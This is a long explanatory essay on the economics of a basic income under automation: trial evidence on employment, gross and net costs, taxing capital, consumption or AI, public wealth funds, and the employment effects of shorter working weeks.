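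Under the first rule, a family receiving the average early payment of €490 gained nothing from a job paying €400. Employment was 34% lower than in the comparison group under this rule and 16% lower under the gentler one. Comparing the two rules is a direct test of the substitution effect, which accounts for about half of the fall in employment under full withdrawal.

Verlaat and colleagues also estimate the income effect separately, and find that every €100 a month lowers employment by about one percentage point. On that estimate, the average payment of €490 would lower employment by about 5 points even if families could keep all their earnings. This is a bigger response per euro than in Germany, perhaps because the families started with so little. Their monthly income averaged about €400, a quarter of the poverty line for a family of four, and the benefit roughly doubled it. For the first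 time, some could probably afford to have one adult stay at home. The effects appear to have been strongest among women and parents, which suggests that people gave up paid work to care for relatives. However, this pattern varies between the survey and the employment records.

A low withdrawal rate would thus avoid much, but not all, of the harm to incentives. It would also extend the benefit to people with higher earnings, who would then face a withdrawal rate they did not face before.

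The American government ran four experiments with a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980. It guaranteed families an income of between 50% and 140% of the poverty line and reduced the payment by 30 to 80 cents for each dollar they earned. On average, employment fell by 22.5% among wives and 3.5% among husbands, according to a 1985 summary that Verlaat and colleagues cite.

The experiments probably exaggerated how much the payments reduced work. Families received more if they reported lower earnings, which gave them a reason to conceal some work, and many dropped out. Some sites did not assign families properly at random. A recent reanalysis of the properly randomized sites found no effect on how much single mothers worked.

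### What the trials leave out

None of the trials included people like the resident on €8,000, who pays for the basic income. The trials also did not raise taxes on recipients, although Barcelona and the earlier American experiments withdrew the benefit as their income rose. A rough calculation shows how much these omissions could matter.

The *participation elasticity* is the percentage change in employment for each 1% change in the amount people keep from a job. If the end of compulsory programmes did not itself reduce employment, the first-year Finnish results rule out a value above 0.16. Allowing for part-time jobs, the Barcelona estimates for a family of four range from 0.39 to 0.49, but they also include the effect of being richer.

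The flat tax in the example reduces the share of earnings that people keep from 100% to 75%. Employment then falls by about 4.5% if the elasticity is 0.16, and by about 11% if it is 0.4. If earnings fall by the same percentages, the average drops from €4,000 to €3,820 or €3,560, and a 25% tax funds a basic income of €955 or €890. The government could raise the rate to restore the full €1,000, but people would then keep less of what they earn.

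Neither elasticity comes from a representative population, so this calculation shows only the order of magnitude. Existing taxes would make the effect larger. Someone who now keeps 70 of each extra 100 earned would keep 45 after a further 25-point tax, a loss of over a third, compared with a quarter for someone who paid no tax before.

Trials also end, and the effect of this is harder to guess. Three years of payments are a small part of a lifetime's income, so someone who spreads spending evenly over life would save most of the money and hardly change their hours, but would respond much more to a permanent income. But the recipients in Texas and Illinois saved almost nothing on balance and used nearly all the money as it came, either to spend more or to work less. Their response to a permanent payment may therefore not be many times larger.

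On the other hand, few people would choose a different education or give up a career for a payment that stops after three years, but a permanent basic income could affect both choices over decades. Returning to work may also be difficult. In Barcelona, employment remained lower for at least six months after the last payment. The la Caixa Foundation (2025) describes a project led by Ramos to follow the families' work and their children's education five years after the programme.

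Wages and prices don't adjust in a trial either, since 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million people are too few to affect them. If everyone received a basic income and many cleaners cut their hours, employers would have to offer cleaners more, which would draw some of them back and raise the price of cleaning. If unemployment is high, someone else may take the job that a recipient leaves. A trial would then record the fall in the recipient's employment but miss the rise in the other person's.

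Some critics fear that employers would pay less if workers also received a basic income. Maximilian Kasy, who worked on the German trial, and Lukas Lehner consider this unlikely in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). They argue that workers who can afford to leave can more easily ask for higher pay, and that wages would normally fall only if the basic income made people want to work more. In the German trial, the lowest wage at which recipients said they would accept a new job was about the same as in the comparison group, which is consistent with this view. But employers had no reason to change the wages they offered, because hardly any of their staff received the payment.

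### A permanent basic income in a model

Economists have to build a model to study a permanent, tax-funded basic income across generations. Daruich and Fernández (2024) built one for the United States in *Universal Basic Income*. Households in the model decide how much to work, save, and invest in their own education and their children's skills. They risk losing income from work and cannot borrow freely to get through bad times. Daruich and Fernández chose the model's settings to match data on American households, then added a basic income and the taxes to pay for it.

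Daruich and Fernández find large losses in welfare, whichever of several forms of taxation pays for the basic income. In an earlier version of the paper, they found gains for older people and large losses for younger people and future generations. That division makes sense because older people receive the payment but have fewer years left of paying tax on wages, and most have already finished investing in skills.

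To find the cause, Daruich and Fernández built versions of the model that fit the same data but leave out one long-run link at a time. Parents' investment in their children accounted for most of the loss. If extra tuition would raise a child's future earnings by €400 a month, the child would keep all €400 without the flat tax but only €300 with it, so parents have less reason to pay for the tuition. If many parents decide against it, the next generation earns less and pays less tax. The government then needs a higher tax rate to fund the same basic income, which gives the next parents even less reason to pay for tuition.

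A three-year trial could not detect this process. It might detect an opposing effect, since a payment also helps parents who want to spend money on their children but don't have it. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents in the Texas and Illinois trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. This does not refute the model, because the trial tested only the payment, and in the model the damage comes from the tax, which those parents never paid.

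Another reply is that the conditional benefits a basic income would replace are flawed. *The Imperfections of Conditional Programs and the Case for Universal Basic Income* presents a model that starts from those flaws. The families in Barcelona's trial, for example, were far below the poverty line, but only 9% were receiving Catalonia's social assistance when the trial began, because strict rules excluded many people with low-paid or unstable jobs. A model that assumes existing benefits reach everyone who qualifies would understate what a basic income adds.

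Better conditional benefits could also fix part of that problem at a lower cost. In an article on the paper by Daniela Blei, Arizona State University economist Gustavo Ventura goes further and says that other economic models show basic income is "generically a bad idea". Blei's article suggests spending the money on early childhood education or on cash for people who need it most. Those alternatives avoid paying the rich, but a means-tested payment brings back the withdrawal rates that did so much harm in Barcelona.

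The most important assumption for automation is that wages continue to provide most income. Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. A basic income is then more valuable as insurance, but workers still pay for it, and skills still raise their wages. This describes partial automation. If machines made most skills worthless on the labour market, parents would have little reason to invest in their children's skills with or without the tax, and the main source of the welfare losses would be much weaker.

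### Is less work a loss?

A cleaner who produces €20 of value in an hour might earn €20 and pay €5 of it under the flat tax. If she gives up the hour, she loses €15 and gains free time that she presumably values at €15 or more, since she could have kept working. Everyone else loses the €5 in tax. Counting the full €20 as a cost of the basic income leaves out what her free time is worth to her.

Kasy and Lehner make this argument for small changes in benefits generally in the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity paper. It follows that the cost to the rest of society is the lost public revenue, which can be far smaller than the lost output. In Germany, the loss was about €94 a month in taxes and social contributions for each €1,200 paid, or 8 cents per euro, although the estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero. In Barcelona, Verlaat and colleagues estimated the extra cost to the government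 at 12 cents per euro of benefit with partial withdrawal and 34 cents with full withdrawal.

The argument depends on people judging well what is good for them and on their free time affecting nobody else. But others may benefit if parents use the time to look after their children, and people who become isolated may come to regret working less. Results on recipients' wellbeing differed between trials. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) found in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* that the German recipients had better mental health and were more satisfied with their lives. In Texas and Illinois, recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group.

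Employment figures also don't include some of what people gain. Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter, followed people who received about $1,300 a month in pilots near San Francisco, partly funded by Google. He told Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) about a mother who used the money to take in her own mother and sister while she attended community college. Kasy and Lehner add that cash does not give long-term unemployed people the daily structure and company that a job can provide, so they would also offer a job guarantee.

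Automation reduces what society loses when people work less, provided that machines can do their work. If a machine can clean for €3 an hour, replacing an hour of a cleaner's work costs €3. Under full automation, this would apply to all work, and society would lose very little if people stopped working.

When only some jobs are automated, it matters who stops working, and a basic income encourages nurses to work less just as much as it does claims clerks. A hospital can raise a nurse's pay to keep her, but under the flat tax it has to spend an extra €100 for her to take home an extra €75.

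The cheap machine also reduces the revenue that pays for the basic income. If competition from machines cut average earnings from €4,000 to €1,000 a month, the 25% tax would raise only €250 per resident, even if everybody worked the same hours as before. A tax on earnings would not apply to the income that now went to the machines' owners.

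## Who would pay for a basic income if wages shrink?

As wages shrink, so does the revenue from taxing them, so the state would have to fund a basic income by taxing the owners of the machines, taxing what people buy, or owning some of the capital itself. The cost depends on whether one counts every payment or subtracts what people pay in tax towards their own basic income.

### Gross cost and net cost

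*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone in the United States, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. The *gross cost*, the sum of all the payments, would be $5.1 trillion a year for about 340 million residents. That is roughly a sixth of the country's gross domestic product (GDP) and nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

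Most people would also pay tax towards the basic income. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts American personal income at about 80% of GDP, so a flat tax of about 21% on all of it would cover the gross cost. Someone with an income of $72,000 would pay about $15,000 in tax and get $15,000 back. The gross cost includes all of that $15,000 payment, although it makes the recipient no richer and costs nobody else anything. The *net cost* excludes money that people in effect pay to themselves. It is the total lost by people who pay more of the tax than they get back, which equals the total gained by those who get back more than they pay.

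With a flat tax, the net cost is the gross cost multiplied by the share of all income that would have to move from people above the average to people below it to make all incomes equal. That share can't exceed the Gini coefficient. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. If the members of each household share their income, the net cost is therefore at most $2.1 trillion, or 7% of GDP.

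Replacing existing benefits lowers both the gross and the net cost. Social Security, the American public pension system, pays more than 50 million retired workers, and $15,000 is less than two thirds of the average pension. If the basic income replaced the first $15,000 of each pension, the government would save about $750 billion. If these pensioners also paid none of the new tax, nothing would change for them. The payments to everyone else would cost about $4.35 trillion gross and at most about $1.8 trillion net, if incomes in that group are about as unequal as in the whole population.

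The saving is possible only because the pensioners gain nothing. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by the economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, which found that a basic income would send a much larger share of the money to childless, non-elderly, non-disabled households than existing programmes do. Unless total spending rose a great deal, the people who now receive the most help would get less.

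The net cost is the spending power that some people give up to others, and opponents who compare the $5 trillion gross cost with the federal budget exaggerate it. The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate, which affects the incentive to work. Supporters who quote only the net cost leave out that the woman on $72,000 keeps 21 cents less of every extra dollar, even though she breaks even. If all Americans had the same income, the net cost would be zero, but the tax rate would still be 21%.

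That rate would come on top of existing taxes. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that all American taxes together equal a flat tax of about 31% on personal income. Adding a $15,000 basic income that replaced no benefits would raise this to 52%.

### How automation changes the tax base

Suppose a country wants to pay a basic income worth 20% of its national income. The table shows the tax rate it would need on each kind of income, assuming nobody changes their behaviour in response.

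| Capital share | Tax on capital income only | Tax on wages only | Tax on all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% | 100% | 20% |

As the capital share doubles from 40% to 80%, the necessary tax on capital income halves, while the necessary tax on wages triples. People would stop working long before a wage tax reached 100%. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that such a tax can raise, as a share of output:

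maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε is the percentage by which people work more when the share of their wage that they keep rises by 1%. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the capital share is 40%, and at most 18% when it is 80%. Raising that 18% requires a tax rate of 91%, and the revenue still doesn't cover the basic income, let alone schools and hospitals. If output grew fast enough, revenue could grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of output.

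Automation would make the basic income easier to fund from capital, but by much less than the fall from 50% to 25% in the first column of the table suggests, because existing public spending also relies on taxes on wages. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that European Union countries tax labour income at 37% and capital income at 19.6% on average. At those rates, the two taxes raise 30% of national income when the capital share is 40%, but only 23% when it is 80%. To make up that difference and pay for the basic income as well, the state would have to tax capital at about 53% when the capital share is 80%, compared with about 70% when it is 40%.

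Bastani and colleagues built a model of the EU economy, with no basic income, to estimate how this difference in tax rates affects public finances. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Output grows by 12%. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If public services expand as fast as demand for them, the government deficit rises by 0.87% of output, and the shift from labour to capital income accounts for nearly all of the increase.

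If public services stay unchanged, the deficit falls by 1.54% of output instead. But private consumption grows by 17% in that case, and voters might not accept hospitals that don't improve too. Public services can grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but demand for them grows by 11.3%. Automation on this scale would leave European governments with little or nothing to spare for a basic income unless they raised taxes or limited the growth of public services.

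Dynan and colleagues find a similar loss in the United States. In their most disruptive scenario, AI makes GDP 35% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise be, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They estimate that the federal government would tax this income at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% on those households' income. Federal debt would end up lower by 49% of GDP, compared with 94% if the same households received part of the extra income as wages.

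### Which owners would earn the income

"Capital" covers data centres, robots, farmland and the software that runs an AI model, and these need not become more valuable together. Growiec and colleagues begin with the production function

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Output Y comes from physical capital K and from instructions, which either human thinking H or AI software can supply. Physical capital includes computers and robots. A delivery van, for example, needs a driver, either a person or a program. Vans and drivers can't replace each other, so a company with ten vans gains little from a thousand more drivers.

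The three scenarios depend on whether people and software can replace each other. In one version of the model, the income of AI software relative to that of human work is proportional to (AI/H)^ω, where AI is the amount of software and H the amount of human work. Suppose the two incomes start out equal and the amount of software then grows a hundredfold relative to human work. If ω is −1, software and human work complement each other, and software's income falls to a hundredth of human income. If ω is 0.5, software can replace people, and its income rises to ten times theirs.

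| Scenario | Share of human work | Share of physical capital | Share of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Settles above zero | Settles above zero | Falls towards zero |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Settles above zero | Settles above zero | Falls towards zero |
| AI fully automates all essential tasks | Falls towards zero | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards zero |

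Income goes to those who supply whatever is scarce, which under partial automation includes human work. Under full automation, a program that drives delivery vans costs almost nothing to copy, so the owners of the vans receive the income. Owners of AI software may earn a great deal during the transition, until a shortage of people or machines limits their income.

This is why Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI services to fade as a source of revenue. Such a tax might charge for each *token*, the fragment of text that AI companies count to bill their customers. At first it could reduce inequality even more than a general capital tax, because the ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than that of other capital. But it would soon raise very little as AI services' share of income shrank toward zero, so Growiec and colleagues would tax computers and robots instead.

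The forecast depends on software continuing to grow faster than machines. If the two grow at the same rate, which the paper also assumes for the long run, their shares of income stay constant and the tax does not fade under full automation. The forecast also depends on competition, because a company that is the only supplier of a good driving program can charge far more than the cost of copying it.

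### How the source of the money affects inequality

A basic income can reduce inequality a lot, a little or not at all, depending on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues claim that the payment alone, before anyone is taxed, leaves inequality unchanged. To test this, suppose a worker earns 20 and an owner earns 80. If each receives 10, they have 30 and 90.

The gap between them is still 60, so the variance of their incomes is unchanged. But the paper measures inequality after dividing each income by the average, which rises from 50 to 60. The variance of these relative incomes falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Growiec and colleagues concede that the Gini coefficient would change slightly. In this example it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, because the worker's share of total income rises from a fifth to a quarter. The claim is therefore false for the paper's own measure, although it is true of absolute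 gaps.

An unfunded payment also doesn't create any goods. If the state printed the money while output remained at 100, prices would rise by about 20%, and the two incomes would buy what 25 and 75 bought before. Until wages and profits caught up, inflation would work like a flat tax. Growiec and colleagues are right that the choice of tax matters more than the payment itself:

| How the state funds 10 each | Worker | Owner | Gini coefficient |
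|---|---|---|---|
| No basic income | 20 | 80 | 0.30 |
| 25% tax on capital income | 30 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 20% tax on all income | 26 | 74 | 0.24 |
| 100% tax on wages | 10 | 90 | 0.40 |

The same basic income cuts the Gini coefficient by a third if the owner funds it and raises the coefficient by a third if the worker does.

The amount also has to keep up with the economy. A fixed payment would fall from 20% to 10% of national income in about 14 years if national income grew by 5% a year, and in about seven if it grew by 10%. Linking the payment to prices would protect what it buys, but recipients would still fall behind the owners of capital. Growiec and colleagues would link it to capital income. With a constant 50% tax on that income, the payment would grow from 20% to 40% of national income as capital's share rose from 40% to 80%. They expect owners of capital to lobby for a slower increase.

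Finance ministries would have a reason to side with the owners. Bastani and colleagues find that if existing European cash benefits rose only with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2% of output in their main scenario, more than enough to offset the higher deficit. The state would save that money because people on benefits would not share in the growth.

### Capital that moves, hides or belongs to foreigners

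The 25% tax in the example applies to all capital income, which makes up 80% of total income. If half of the capital income escapes the tax, the rate on the rest has to rise to 50% to raise the same revenue, which gives its owners more reason to avoid the tax too.

Owners can invest abroad, or keep their factories where they are and move only the profits. According to Dynan and colleagues, companies move profits mainly by placing their patents and software in low-tax countries, choosing a convenient legal form, and shifting income and costs between subsidiaries. A country that raises its taxes alone gets less revenue and loses more growth than it would if other countries raised theirs too. One proposal cited by Growiec and colleagues would base a company's contribution on its sales within the country, which it can't move without losing customers.

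Land can't be moved either, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But income from natural resources is less than 5% of all income, so even a 100% tax on it would pay for less than a quarter of the basic income in the example. Another proposal is for governments to limit the number of robots and AI computers, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would pay before they built the machines, when there were no profits from them to hide.

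Many countries have a more basic problem, because the owners of the AI they use live abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company. The company charges well above its costs and collects the difference as a licence fee, equal to about 13% of the country's output. Local firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporation tax captures almost none of it. The foreign owners use the money to buy local assets and end up owning 69% of the country's capital.

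| Policy in the simulation | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Domestic taxes combined | 5.2 | 48% |

Even the highest revenue in the table would pay for only about a quarter of a basic income worth 20% of national income. Treaties would also limit the tax on licence fees, and levies on digital revenue have already caused disputes with the United States.

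In Wossnig's simulation, a levy on AI revenue raises more than twice as much as a tax on robots, whereas Growiec and colleagues expect such a levy to become irrelevant. The two papers assume different markets. In Wossnig's, robots earn only a competitive return and AI companies keep their power to charge high prices. In the other, the price of software falls roughly to what an additional copy contributes. Wossnig's ranking is more plausible if a few companies continue to control AI. If good models become cheap and widely available, a government would do better to tax the machines. It could levy both taxes and see which raised more.

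Wossnig assumed the size of the licence fee rather than estimating it. The foreign share of 69% is also at the high end for a fee of that size, because foreigners in the main simulation can spend their income only on British assets, while in reality they could also buy British goods. However, the fee could grow to a quarter of output or more if AI companies gained market power.

Bastani and colleagues similarly find that the deficit rises by 2.9% of output if foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds and EU countries tax only their own residents' capital income. That is more than three times the increase in the main scenario, and the deficit rises even if public services do not grow. If the countries instead tax capital where it operates, the increase is 0.8% when services follow demand and 0.2% when they stay fixed.

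Foreign ownership can also make inequality figures misleading. In Wossnig's simulation, the Gini coefficient of wealth is 0.54 if the AI company is foreign and 0.60 if it belongs to residents. The country with the foreign-owned company looks more equal because the richest owners live abroad, but it is poorer. If the owners are residents, the country can tax their wealth, and a 5% tax lowers inequality to about the level in the foreign-owned case.

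### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood would make consumption the main tax base as wages shrink, because taxing it discourages saving less than taxing capital income does. Suppose an investment turns €100 into €200. With a 25% tax on purchases, the investor can buy goods worth €80 today or €160 if she waits, so waiting still doubles what she can buy. A 50% tax on capital income would reduce her €200 to €150, so she would have less reason to invest. With less investment, society would have fewer machines to tax later.

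A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. If the tax on purchases is τ, the equivalent rate on wages and wealth is τ / (1 + τ), so a 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on both. Owners can't avoid the tax by saving, because they or their heirs pay it when they spend the money. If there were no wages, a very high consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally to everyone would bring people close to equal consumption without affecting investment.

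No real government could go that far. High rates encourage smuggling and undeclared sales, and people would do more for themselves instead of buying taxed goods and services. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on ordinary capital income once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit. They would also tax *rents*, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a company would build a data centre for a 5% return but earns 12% because it has no competitors, the state can tax part of the extra seven points without stopping the project. Rents are hard to tell from rewards for risk, since a successful investment looks very profitable in hindsight.

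A consumption tax also reduces what the basic income can buy. With a 25% tax, €1,000 buys goods worth €800 before tax, so the government has to set the payment higher. Workers pay the tax too, which is why Growiec and colleagues find that it reduces inequality less than a tax on capital. This drawback becomes smaller as wages fall.

A consumption tax fails if those who control capital spend very little. A few people might own most AI companies and already have everything they want, or AI systems might control capital and use it to build more data centres. Most output would then go into further investment, which the tax would not cover. Korinek and Lockwood call for a direct tax on AI capital in that case, and compare it to a harvest because taking more now leaves less to grow.

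In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually around 4%. If AI capital of 100 would grow to 120 in a year, the state would take 4.8 and leave 115.2. A more realistic assumption about how people weigh present against future consumption raises the rate to about 11%, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to postpone consumption. The state would then take nearly 13.

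### Owning the capital instead

A state that owns a quarter of all capital is entitled to the same income as one that taxes all capital income at 25%. The state could hold its shares in a *public wealth fund* and decide each year how to use the returns, or give residents their own claims on the shares through universal basic capital.

Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital to a tax-funded basic income in one respect, because it makes both ownership and after-tax income more equal. The payments also follow capital income, so politicians do not have to agree on an increase. The ban on selling the claims is essential because people with urgent debts would otherwise sell, and after some years most of the claims would belong to people who were already rich.

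Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why public ownership of shares may last longer than a tax. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving away a public shareholding would face more political and legal obstacles. Companies try to report low profits to the tax authorities, but they want to pay their shareholders, who would include the public, as much as possible. People may also regard a dividend as income from their own property and a benefit as charity.

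Korinek and Lockwood point out that ownership also works as insurance. If AI turns out to be less profitable than expected, the fund pays little, but most people still have their wages. If profits come to make up most of national income, the fund pays more when people need it most. A country without AI companies of its own can buy shares in foreign ones and so receive income it could not tax.

A government that owns shares in companies receives only the profits they pay out as dividends. If the capital share is 80% of national income and companies reinvest half their profits, a public stake of a quarter yields only 10% of national income in cash. A tax can also apply to reinvested profits. In Wossnig's simulation, foreign owners reinvest most of their returns, so a tax on their dividends alone would collect almost nothing while automation is under way.

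The larger problem is acquiring the shares. At a return of 5%, a fund would have to be worth four times national income to pay out 20% of it each year. If a state invested 2% of national income every year and reinvested all the returns while the economy grew by 3% a year, it would need about 80 years to build a fund that size. Borrowing to buy the shares would be quicker, but the public would lose money if they earned less than the interest on the debt. The state could also require companies to give it new shares, which amounts to a tax on existing owners.

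*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies receiving major public research grants, computing resources or contracts give 1% to 5% of their equity to a public fund. Nobody has tested the scheme. Even if every company gave 5% and capital received 80% of national income, the fund would be entitled to only 4% of national income.

Timing also affects the price. Once investors expect large profits from AI, share prices reflect them, so a fund that buys then pays the current owners for the gains it wants to distribute. It could try to buy earlier, before companies are listed on a stock exchange. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and much of the new AI wealth is in such firms. But a public fund that invested in young companies would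 have some conspicuous failures, and its managers would face pressure to favour companies with political connections.

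## Does a shorter working week create jobs?

French and Canadian politicians and German trade unions have cut the standard working week, hoping to reduce unemployment. Economists who studied the results mostly found no rise in employment, and several found a fall. In most cases employees kept their weekly pay, so each hour of their work became more expensive. Employment held up best where the state paid part of the extra cost.

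### Sharing out 4,000 hours

*Work-sharing* means cutting each person's hours so that more people can have jobs. Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. If the week falls to 32 hours and people produce as much per hour as before, the firm needs 125 people to do the same work. Twenty-five unemployed people find jobs, but if everyone receives the old weekly pay, the payroll rises by 25%.

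Supporters often reply that rested employees produce more per hour, which the four-day week trials try to measure. But if productivity rises, the firm needs fewer new people:

| Rise in hourly productivity | Staff needed for the same output | Payroll at the old weekly pay | Payroll at the old hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | +25% | unchanged |
| 10% | 114 | +14% | −9% |
| 25% | 100 | unchanged | −20% |

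If weekly pay stays the same when hours are cut, an employer's payroll grows by the same percentage as its staff. Campaigners can't promise both unchanged costs for employers and new jobs for the unemployed unless employees accept lower weekly pay or the state makes up the difference.

The case for sharing work is also about fairness. ZNetwork's *Liberation through vacation* defends the French 35-hour week as a way to create full-time jobs without loss of pay, and to narrow the gaps between men and women and between occupations. If some people work 40 hours and others none, sharing the work more equally could be worthwhile even if total output fell a little.

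The usual objection is that the argument commits the lump-of-labour fallacy by taking the 4,000 hours as given. Portuguese legislators openly made this assumption in 1983, when they restricted overtime, citing the need to "distribute existing work among as many employees as possible" (translated in Asai, Lopes and Tondini, *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, 2023). But the number of hours a firm wants depends on what they cost. As Hunt (1998) explains in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*, a firm whose costs rise will produce less, and will make what it still produces with less labour and more of other things, such as machines. If the firm in the example raises its prices and loses 20% of its sales, its original 100 people can make everything it sells in 32 hours each, and if it loses more than that, it will cut jobs.

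This objection is weaker when something other than cost limits output. In a slump, a firm may have a fixed number of orders to fill, and Asai and colleagues note that work-sharing is more likely to succeed in that case. *Working Time Reduction and Employment in a Finite World* (2020) models an economy that depends on a natural resource. If the resource is unlimited, a shorter week lowers employment, but the result can change if the resource is scarce.

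The objection also assumes that employers compete hard for workers. The only large employer in a town can pay people less than their work is worth to it and make them work longer than they would like. A law that shortens the week and raises hourly pay may then reduce the employer's profits without reducing employment. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, accept this argument but doubt that the gain would last, because the employer could hold back later pay rises until hourly pay was as low as before.

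### Fixed costs, overtime and skills

Replacing 100 employees who work 40 hours a week with 125 who work 32 raises an employer's costs even if weekly pay falls in proportion to hours, because each employee also brings costs that don't depend on hours, such as recruitment, training and equipment. If these come to €200 a week per person and pay is €20 an hour, the 100 employees cost €1,000 each, or €100,000 a week in total. The 125 employees cost €840 each, or €105,000 in total.

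The firm could also keep its 100 employees on 40 hours and pay the last eight as overtime. With a 25% premium, each employee would cost €1,040, for a total of €104,000. That is less than the total cost with 25 more employees, so the firm would hire nobody, and its employees would get more money but no more free time. With a 50% premium, the total would be €108,000, and hiring would be cheaper.

According to Hunt, the legal overtime premium in the late 1990s was 50% in the United States, and in France it was 25% for the first eight hours and 50% after that. In Portugal, the first hour of overtime cost 50% extra and the second 75%. Asai and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of Portuguese firms used paid overtime, even after the standard week was shortened.

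A firm also has to find people who can do the work, and a shortage of one skill can prevent it from hiring people who have another. Suppose the 100 employees are 90 assemblers and 10 toolmakers, and the factory needs them in that proportion. To maintain its output at 32 hours, it needs about 22 more assemblers and two or three more toolmakers. If it can't find any toolmakers, output falls by a fifth and the factory has no work for extra assemblers.

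On the other hand, a shorter week may attract people who could not or would not work 40 hours, such as parents of young children. Higher hourly pay makes the jobs more attractive too. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a cut in hours raises or lowers employment.

### What happened when employees kept their pay

In February 1982, France's new socialist government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and about 90% of workers kept their monthly pay. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, Crépon and Kramarz (2000) used yearly interviews with the same people to compare those who had worked 40 hours in March 1981 with similar people who had already worked 36 to 39. Those on 40 hours were more likely to be out of work a year later, and Crépon and Kramarz attribute extra job losses of 2% to 4% to the one-hour cut.

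Minimum-wage workers lost their jobs most often. The law guaranteed their old monthly pay, and the government had raised the minimum wage by 5% the previous July, so the hourly cost of employing them rose by 7.5% within a year.

However, a worker who loses a job may be replaced. French firms had to pay their existing minimum-wage staff for 40 hours but could pay a new recruit for 39, which saved about 100 francs a month. This gave some firms a reason to replace workers without cutting the number of jobs. Crépon and Kramarz estimate that extra job losses of about 8% among low-paid workers correspond to a fall of roughly 2% a year in their employment.

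Germany's cuts came through collective bargaining. After a long strike in 1984, metalworkers and printers won a 38.5-hour week from 1985, and the metalworkers' union reached 35 hours in 1995. Other industries cut hours at different speeds, so Hunt could compare them. Actual hours fell by almost as much as standard hours. For each hour cut, hourly pay rose by 2% to 2.4% more than in industries with no cut, which is close to the 2.5% needed to make up for losing one hour in 40. Employees got more free time, and their monthly pay kept up with pay in industries with no cut.

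Hunt's 1996 draft of *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* covers 1984 to 1989 and finds that employment rose by 0.3% to 0.7% for each hour cut from the working week. Sharing the work completely would have required a rise of about 2.6%. The published version, Hunt (1999), extends the data to 1994 and concludes that the cuts may have reduced employment. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small gain or a moderate loss, but neither version supports the unions' hope of a large increase in jobs.

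Some of the freed time also went to shared leisure. Hunt found that when a German man's working week fell by one hour, his employed wife or partner worked about 0.2 hours less.

Portugal cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 between 1996 and 1998. Monthly pay stayed about the same and firms received no subsidy, which makes the reform easier to interpret than France's 2000 reform, but researchers still disagree about it. In *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages*, Raposo and van Ours (2010) found that employees whose hours the law reduced became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, while people who already worked fewer than 40 hours became more likely to lose theirs. Asai and colleagues cite a companion study in which employment grew faster in the local industries that the law affected most.

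In a later version of their paper, Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024) report that employment and output fell at the affected firms, which adjusted by hiring fewer people. They compare firms that kept long hours until the law forced them to change with firms that had already worked shorter hours for years. Their finding is compatible with the greater job security of existing staff, since a firm that dismisses nobody still shrinks if it doesn't replace people who leave. It is harder to reconcile with faster growth in the affected local industries.

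The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Firms that kept long hours had stronger demand for labour before the law, and some of their growth might have faded anyway. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Lopes and Tondini, 2022) instead compared employees under different collective agreements and found only a small effect on employment, which could have been due to chance.

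### What happened elsewhere

Higher hourly pay can't be the whole explanation, because shortening the week without raising hourly pay also failed to create jobs. Between 1997 and 2000, Quebec cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 to stimulate employment, and did not ask employers to make up the lost pay. Skuterud (2007), in *Identifying the Potential of Work-Sharing as a Job-Creation Strategy*, considers this a better test of work-sharing than the European reforms. The weekly hours that full-time workers worked beyond 40 fell by 20%, but employment did not rise.

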